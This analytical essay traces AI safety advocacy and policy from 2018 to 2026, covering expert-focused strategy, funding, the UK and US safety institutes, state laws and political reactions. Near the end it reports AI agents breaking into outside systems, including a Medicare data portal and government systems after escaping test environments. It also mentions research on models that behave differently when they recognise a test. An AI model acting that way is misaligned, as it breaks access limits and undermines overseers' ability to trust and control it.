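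Ties to political parties were just as weak. Leicht noted that no prominent Democrat had campaigned on the party's record of regulating AI. He argued that by 2025 Republicans wanted to punish AI safety for its association with the Democrats, who did not care enough about it to revive it when they next won power. In Britain, the safety network had gained the most from a Conservative prime minister who was far behind in the polls. Many of the unions that felt excluded from Bletchley were affiliated to Labour, which took office eight months later. Labour had its own plans to regulate the largest developers by then, so this may have done the network little harm, but the network had done little to secure its standing with the next government.

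### The moment without a plan

In 2023 a contributor to the forum LessWrong asked why the AI alignment field had not prepared to address the wider world. Several people who had made decisions about that preparation replied in the discussion, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*.

Dan Hendrycks, head of the organisation behind the extinction-risk statement, replied that he had prepared. In 2022, before ChatGPT, he noticed that wealthy and well-connected people at a party were becoming anxious about AI. He also expected language models to become good enough that Google would see them as a threat to its search business. He cut back his technical research and spent much of the year on outreach and introductory documents. He also held back a finished paper for months so that it would come out after GPT-4.

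Another participant, apparently Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, had expected AI risk to become mainstream, but not so suddenly. He had assumed that the community would ask for more as more people were convinced. He wrote that if he had foreseen the speed, he would have wanted the community to have more "huge asks" ready. He thought he could do little to improve public debate, so he had gone to work at a lab, where he could advise the people making important decisions.

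Governments had some proposals available to them in early 2023. RAND's Jeff Alstott was sharing a draft licensing scheme with congressional staff by April, and GovAI and its co-authors published theirs in July. Both were written for officials. For everyone else, participants in the discussion could point to a YouTube channel that began in 2017, a newsletter and a Vox journalist's articles from 2018, and a volunteer project that answered common questions. These were useful but depended on a few motivated people, and none was a campaign or a press office. Ben Cottier, another of the 17 interviewees, wished the field had been better prepared for the "reckoning moment", with clearer arguments and good answers to the obvious objections.

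Several things had discouraged preparation. One volunteer recalled that prominent thinkers had so little faith in public debate that they sometimes talked others out of trying to reach a wide audience. Many early researchers also expected an AI to improve itself so fast that it would go from harmless to uncontrollable almost at once, which would leave voters no time to see the danger and respond. Three interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* said the field had underrated the public and government as a way to reduce risk. One of them, Jamie Bernardi, attributed this to a general mistrust of governments.

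### What the money paid for

The network's spending shows the same preference for experts. The exact share that went to public work is hard to determine because Open Philanthropy gave general support to organisations that did both research and advocacy, but its largest known grants give a rough idea. The foundation had given CSET $97 million by 2021, and it gave RAND $26 million in 2023. The Center for AI Safety, the grantee that did most to reach newspapers, received $9.2 million in its two large grants before the statement. Even if the center spent all of that on publicity, it was about a thirteenth of what CSET and RAND together received.

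The center was fundraising during the LessWrong discussion, and Hendrycks told readers that it was short of money and wanted to pay for a writer. Elmore was raising money for her salary that autumn. The movement had tens of millions of dollars for think tanks and could easily have met both requests, so donors' priorities explain the shortage better than a lack of funds does.

The preference for expert work continued after 2023. Between January 2024 and late 2025 the foundation put more than $205 million into its programme on advanced AI, according to Transformer, which gets most of its funding from the same foundation. The recipients were non-profits, universities and individual researchers. Some of them campaign, so this figure doesn't show what share went to public work either.

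### The case for staying quiet

The best defence of the network is that public outreach before ChatGPT would probably have failed. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the economy and health care had drawn far more public attention than AI for 15 years, with no sign that this would change. Any media plan would have needed rewriting every couple of years, because the technology, the arguments and the policies kept changing. The people available to carry it out were mostly computer scientists with no particular skill at talking to the public.

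YouGov's second poll gives this argument some support. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Young people were also twice as worried as the over-65s, which may be because they use the tools more. But if experience with the technology makes people worry, a campaign in 2018 would have asked them to fear something they had never seen.

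Defenders also feared that publicity would divide people along party lines. Elmore accepted this danger. Her worst case was that Donald Trump would adopt the slogan "Pause AI" and Democrats would oppose it overnight. But she thought AI would become a partisan issue whatever its critics did, and that a varied coalition would be the best protection. Polls in 2023 showed the parties still close together on AI, so there was time to build one.

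The fear that publicity would speed up the race to build AI is less convincing, because the quiet strategy had already helped to start that race. Its advocates had brought the idea of superintelligent AI to the people with the money and skill to build it, and worries about safety played some part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Daniel Filan, an interviewee, said that if climate campaigners had founded the three biggest oil companies, people would suspect something had gone wrong.

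The network was not caught completely unprepared. A LessWrong commenter who rejected the premise of the discussion pointed out that, within a year of the FTX scandal, famous scientists had signed a credible statement, most major Western newspapers had run sympathetic articles, and Britain was spending millions on safety. The commenter credited 20 years of groundwork. This is a fair description of what went well, but nearly all of it depended on experts, editors and ministers staying interested.

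Some insiders were still arguing in 2026 that the field undervalued behind-the-scenes work. In France, where the president and a few ministerial advisers make most of the important decisions on AI, persuading three or four people may achieve more than winning over hundreds of members of parliament. An advocate can earn an official's trust by helping with their current work, and raise the larger danger later. French advocates say they used this approach to add questions about whistleblowers and risk thresholds to an international reporting scheme for AI companies, a change that marches would probably not have achieved.

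The same advocates admit that an election can end such access. Outsiders also can't judge work they don't see, so nobody corrects it when it is poor. Elmore had these weaknesses in mind. The best insiders now use public opinion to make their case. A French adviser with a poll showing nine people in favour of limits on AI for every one against can promise a minister that the policy carries little political risk.

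### Campaigns since 2023

In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, published in late 2025, activists describe their attempts to build what was missing. PauseAI has branches in Britain and the United States, forbids members to break the law and welcomes anyone who supports its proposals, whatever worries them about AI. A more confrontational group, Stop AI, also campaigns against superintelligence. In 2025 activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike. One of them, Michael Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he thought a one-day protest was too easy to ignore.

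These groups are still small. Elmore has said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". The groups also bring risks that the old network avoided. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist who was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. Research on the effects of radical groups in other movements is mixed. Drivers hated Insulate Britain for blocking roads, but the research group Social Change Lab credits the protests with drawing attention to home insulation and so helping more moderate groups win policy changes.

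In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute tried to build a much broader alliance. Its new statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. Signatories of the extinction-risk statement had only asked leaders to take experts seriously. In 2022, few people in the safety network would have proposed making development depend on public consent.

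Other campaigners combine public pressure with briefings. ControlAI has met more than 140 British lawmakers and asks them to sign a public statement. In the United States, safety advocates have also begun spending on elections, where they face Leading the Future, a network of political committees that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. That sum is slightly more than CSET received from Open Philanthropy by 2021.

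The largest disagreement now is over whether to ally with other groups that want limits on AI. Hollywood writers, people fighting a local data centre and researchers who fear superintelligence all want such limits, but they have no common demand. Climate campaigners disagree about almost everything except the need to limit warming, and Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks that single aim holds them together. Minh Nguyen, who moved from climate activism to AI safety, expects people with a poor grasp of the facts to overwhelm a broad alliance, citing arguments about data centres' water use. Leicht warns that every badly drafted law such an alliance gets passed will later count against the safety experts who supported it.

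Data centres and jobs are the AI issues that voters already care about, so an alliance that is too cautious to discuss them will keep the approval of 91% of the public but win very few votes. Safety groups could support neighbours who want a say over a data centre without repeating claims about water that the groups believe are wrong.

### What people could have foreseen in 2022

The lack of allies was the easiest gap to foresee. Groups concerned with algorithmic bias were well known before ChatGPT, and the White House had taken up many of their ideas in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. Two years earlier, Belfield had counted such groups and the safety researchers as part of one community. Getting to know these groups would have taken little effort and no forecast of when AI would become famous.

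The network could also have prepared for sudden attention. Hendrycks expected it, based on evidence that many of his colleagues also had. Others could have prepared without knowing when it would come, because Belfield had warned in 2020 that experts would lose influence as the subject became more political. It would have cost little to train a group of speakers, draft a few clear demands for ordinary voters and set up a small campaign fund. The hindsight objection on LessWrong, that the field might have prepared for any of many possible futures, is weaker here because these preparations would have been useful in most of them.

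Donors who declined to pay for a popular movement in 2018 made a reasonable decision given what they knew. Even in 2022, nobody had good evidence that most Americans would back a pause the following spring, and in 2026, with AI in constant use, hardly any Americans call it the country's main problem. The donors had less excuse after April 2023, when polls showed majorities for a pause.

Party ties are the hardest case. In 2022, the United States was already due to elect a president in November 2024, and Britain had to hold an election by January 2025. The strategy relied on a few people in office, so it needed allies in the parties that might replace them. But close ties to one party could have turned the other against AI safety, and nobody had shown how to win over both while the issue was still too obscure to interest either.

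## Which gains of 2023 lasted, and why

At least one of the safety network's gains from 2023 survived after the politicians behind it lost power, though most should have collapsed if gains without public support are fragile. Sunak lost the general election of July 2024, and Biden left office in January 2025. Trump scrapped Biden's executive order within hours of returning to the White House. But the British institute has outlasted two prime ministers and has far more staff and money than it had under Sunak.

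| Gain | In 2023 | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| British institute (AISI) | Took over from a Taskforce with £100 million; tested models with the labs' consent | £360 million, about 100 staff and a narrower remit; still needs the labs' consent |
| American institute | Announced in November as part of NIST | $10 million a year, on its third name, with no permanent director |
| Biden's executive order | Made companies report safety tests of the largest models | Gone; a voluntary scheme for vetting models dates from June 2026 |
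| Summit series | 28 countries and the EU agreed a declaration on AI risk | Continues, but safety is no longer its main subject |
| International scientific report | Britain proposed it at Bletchley Park | Continues, with Yoshua Bengio as chair |
| Voluntary lab commitments | Promises to the British and American governments about testing | More companies and more promises; state laws have made a few of them compulsory |

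### AISI under three prime ministers

Labour inherited AISI eight months after Bletchley and kept it. When Leicht reviewed Western AI policy in December 2024, he found mostly failures and endangered successes. He made an exception for Britain because the new government seemed to be keeping most of the Conservatives' safety commitments.

The institute's purpose changed the following February. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to work on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

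Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer, lists wording that then disappeared from AISI's public material in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*. "Societal impacts" became "societal resilience", and references to "unequal outcomes" were removed. Rachovitsa argues that AISI now deals only with security, meaning protection against hostile people, whereas safety also covers unintended harm.

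That overstates the change. In May 2026 The New York Times found AISI researchers studying whether models recognise a test and behave differently during it. That is a safety problem in the old sense, and people in the network had worried about it long before most officials heard of it. The subjects AISI dropped mattered more to the unions, rights groups and bias researchers who had felt excluded from Bletchley. The network lost little of what it cared about most, but these groups, its potential allies, had another reason to distrust the institute.

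AISI has also grown. It had 23 technical researchers in January 2024 and about 100 employees in total by May 2026. The New York Times reported that it had £360 million in government backing, but not over how many years. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the American institute's $10 million a year at about an eighth of AISI's annual budget. That implies AISI's budget is roughly £60 million a year, so £360 million would last about six years.

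Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the technology department, which had housed AISI. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* announced on 24 July that the institute would move to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The announcement devoted one sentence to AISI and was mostly about a new AI Taskforce in the same office, led by the former chief scientific adviser Patrick Vallance. The taskforce's job is to spread AI through public services and help the economy grow, and ministers cited the Vaccine Taskforce as a model.

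This is very close to what ministers wanted from the first Taskforce in April 2023, before it turned to safety. That economic plan now has its own body, so nobody has to convert AISI to carry it out. Ilott and Leung, both veterans of the 2023 Taskforce, work with the new body. AISI is now closer to the prime minister than before, but it shares the building with a larger project whose success depends on people using more AI. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI that October as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder.

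### Labour's missing law

Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules that would have given AISI's work the legal force it lacked. The new government's first King's Speech, which set out its planned legislation, worded the promise more weakly. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that the May 2026 speech did not mention an AI bill.

By October ministers were talking about regulation again, but *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that they were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks to cover. Later that month the government proposed a narrower measure, a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and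 test their systems. The government would then have a legal power, which Sunak never sought, instead of relying on the labs' goodwill.

The power was still missing on 18 November, when a committee of 11 MPs from three parties published its findings. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British safeguards. They included

- no statutory power to get access to models;
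- no compulsory reporting of incidents;
- no power to stop a dangerous system;
- no controls on how companies use models internally before release.

Nearly two and a half years after the election, Labour had not passed the law it promised. The closest it had come was a clause in a cyber security bill. The lack of a law fits the claim about fragile gains much better than AISI's survival does. Keeping the institute cost the government some money, but passing the law would have meant a fight with companies whose investment ministers wanted, and few voters would have noticed a delay.

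### America's repeal and partial return

The American AI Safety Institute survived the repeal of Biden's order, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission with bipartisan support.

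Much of the testing continued. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute signs voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. (It got its latest name after Trump signed an order in September 2026 telling officials to say "Super Intelligence" instead of AI.) The word "demonstrable" leaves little room for the loss-of-control dangers that had made Paul Christiano's appointment controversial. The institute also has the new task of guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

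The institute is in poor shape as an organisation. Its budget is still the $10 million that Schumer announced in 2024. ABC News reported that officials hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now filling in as director. The institute also stopped publishing its reports on models, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

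Meanwhile, demand for the institute's work was rising. Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about it (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). On 5 May the institute announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Knowledge Hub Media, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*). The administration, which had dismissed AI safety, was preparing an order on vetting new models.

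The order became milder as officials redrafted it:

1. An early, unsigned draft would have made vetting compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware.
2. A later draft reportedly asked companies to share models for up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but cancelled, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.
3. The order he signed on 2 June asks for up to 30 days. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing system.

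Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. If so, this is a clearer case of industry influence than anything in the British record of 2023, because the text got weaker soon after the calls. Trump had his own reasons for wanting a weaker order, though, and O'Brien noted that some people in the industry had expected a longer review.

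Biden had required companies to report the results of their own tests. Trump's scheme is voluntary, but it goes further by letting the government itself examine models before release. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency, which specialises in codes and electronic spying, decides which models the scheme covers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out that the government could build on testing agreements that began under Biden. Democratic Senator Mark Warner complained to reporters that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

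In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the institute's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and cyber director. Two former officials later told ABC News that staff had been instructed to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while supporters hope closer ties will bring the institute more money and attention.

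Both governments brought their AI testers closer to the head of government in the same year. AISI still publishes some of its results, including those on Mythos, so outsiders are more likely to notice if ministers interfere.

### The summits, the report and the promises

Attention to safety faded faster at the summits than at the institutes. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. Nine months later France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and Vice President JD Vance told the audience, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The host chooses a summit's subject, so Britain could not keep the focus on safety after handing the series on to other countries.

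The network of national safety institutes has survived more quietly. Rachovitsa reports that the United States missed two of its joint testing exercises, and that other members rejected an American and British proposal to change the network's name. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name anyway. South Korea's institute director had told critics, "We are doing science – and safety risks don't suddenly disappear."

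Bengio's international report has continued to cover a wider range of risks than AISI does. The 2025 edition covered loss of control and weapons, but also bias, job losses, privacy and environmental damage. About 100 experts wrote it, with an advisory panel from some 30 countries, and a second edition followed in February 2026. The report outlasted the summits' focus on AI safety, probably because it needs a small staff and willing scientists but doesn't need governments to agree on what to do.

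Of the gains of 2023, the labs' voluntary promises have spread the most. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan based on internal controls and independent audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the accord but called it only "a start". By November the administration had not said how it would check compliance.

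METR, an evaluator from the original network, has gained more from these promises than any government has. Formerly called ARC Evals, it was an early partner of the British Taskforce. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that six METR staff now have access similar to that of employees, and that the company cannot veto their reports. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, and no law obliges it to keep giving METR this access.

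### Why one institute thrived and the other did not

Public demand does not explain the difference. Few British voters had asked for AISI, while American polls showed steady majorities for regulation, which did not save Biden's order. Legal protection does not explain it either. Ministers had created AISI without an act of Parliament, so Starmer or Burnham could have closed it.

AISI's usefulness to the security services is a better explanation. It shares work with them, and its interim director this spring came from GCHQ. AISI recently found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had become much faster at a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours. A spy agency can use that information whether or not it worries about extinction. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) likewise treats the institute's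 early access to models as an advantage for national security and growth. (Cavanaugh was a fellow at GovAI, so this is partly the network's own view.) Britain has no companies to match the American labs, and AISI gives it a reason to be included in discussions about AI.

But the American institute tested for the same dangers and still languished. The US government can learn about models from the NSA and from companies based in the United States, so it depends less on a small office at NIST. When officials decided after Mythos that they needed vetting, they gave the NSA the final say over which models to examine. Testing continued because officials needed it, but that need did not sustain the institute that had been doing it.

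The two cases differ more clearly in cross-party acceptance. In Britain, Labour did not object to what Sunak had built. In the US, Trump had campaigned against Biden's order, and the American institute had arrived alongside it. Leicht warned in 2024 that safety institutes, though they attracted far less opposition than regulation, were vulnerable when governments tied them to contentious policies, and he gave the American one as an example. If he is right, Sunak's refusal to pass a law, which left AISI dependent on the labs, also helped keep it out of party politics.

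The burden on companies is a better explanation of which measures survived than of the gap between the countries. Neither institute could fine a company or delay a model, and OpenAI even urged Washington to increase the American institute's funding. The measures that would have constrained companies did worse. Trump repealed compulsory reporting, Labour postponed its law, and vetting became voluntary before Trump signed the order.

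In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone recommended policies that reduce risk while genuinely serving another of the government's aims. One of her examples was institutes like AISI, which can help ministers spot useful technology and foreign threats as well as catastrophic risks. AISI survived in the way she describes, but if ministers come to value it mainly for growth or defence, they may drop the parts that serve neither. It has never faced a prime minister who disliked it, so nobody knows how it would cope with one.

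### California, New York and Illinois

Several states passed binding rules. In California, supporters of SB 1047 had built a broad coalition by 2024 that included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill after a campaign by technology companies, investors and academics who feared it would harm open-source AI. Leicht expected these opponents to be more effective next time, since they now knew each other and had their arguments ready.

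A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Two of the three groups that sponsored the first bill also sponsored this one, and what the bill required had changed much more than who sponsored it, so a new coalition is unlikely to explain the different result.

| Law | Outcome | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm; be able to shut it down; annual outside audits |
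| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

The details of the three newer laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). New York's bill also became milder before the governor signed it. Legislators had approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the final law allows $1 million.

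Weaker demands therefore look like the main reason these laws passed, but other things had also changed. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had commissioned a report from experts, which gave him a plan of his own. The largest labs had also already promised to do much of what the laws require, such as publishing a safety framework, so making it compulsory was less risky for a governor than creating a new duty.

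Illinois complicates this explanation. Its law, which the governor signed in July 2026, three months after Mythos, brings back the annual audits that California had dropped. Alarm about that model may have made a stronger law possible, or legislators may have found it easier to add a requirement to a type of law that two larger states had already accepted. Either way, passing modest laws did not end support for stricter ones. Trump's order of December 2025, which sought to replace state rules with a national framework, did not stop Illinois from acting either.

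### Who raised the alarm in 2026

Sacks had blamed the network's donors for public fear of AI before the latest alarm began. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces Sacks's figures to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who counted more than $1 billion from a few donors linked to effective altruism. The student blogger Matthew Adelstein replied that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers those donors talked about.

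The timing in 2026 also counts against Sacks. The funding had continued for years, but American vetting resumed within two months of Mythos. Its best-known advocates, a Treasury secretary and a central banker, were worried about banks. The network had little to do with raising that alarm, although it had helped develop the idea of testing models before release.

The wider surge came in the autumn, after AI agents had begun to break into other people's systems. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The British MPs also cited agents that had escaped from test environments and entered government systems. These incidents gave ministers actual events to respond to, not just forecasts.

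Company insiders helped turn these incidents into a political issue. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking Washington to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* recorded a surge of public attention. According to Basu, The New York Times revealed on the day of the White House accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the hacking began. Without insiders, the public would still have known about the break-ins, but much less about what the companies knew beforehand.

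The insiders are hard to count as a separate cause from the old network, because many people from that network, including Karnofsky, now work at the labs. But the employees who signed the letter or resigned made their case in public, unlike the advisers of 2023.

Trump's response was erratic. He called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September (Associated Press), then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members, under the director of national intelligence. It is another body that a president can create or abolish without Congress.

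In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law, which would be harder to undo. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block dangerous training runs. That power resembles the licensing that GovAI and its co-authors suggested in 2023. Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).
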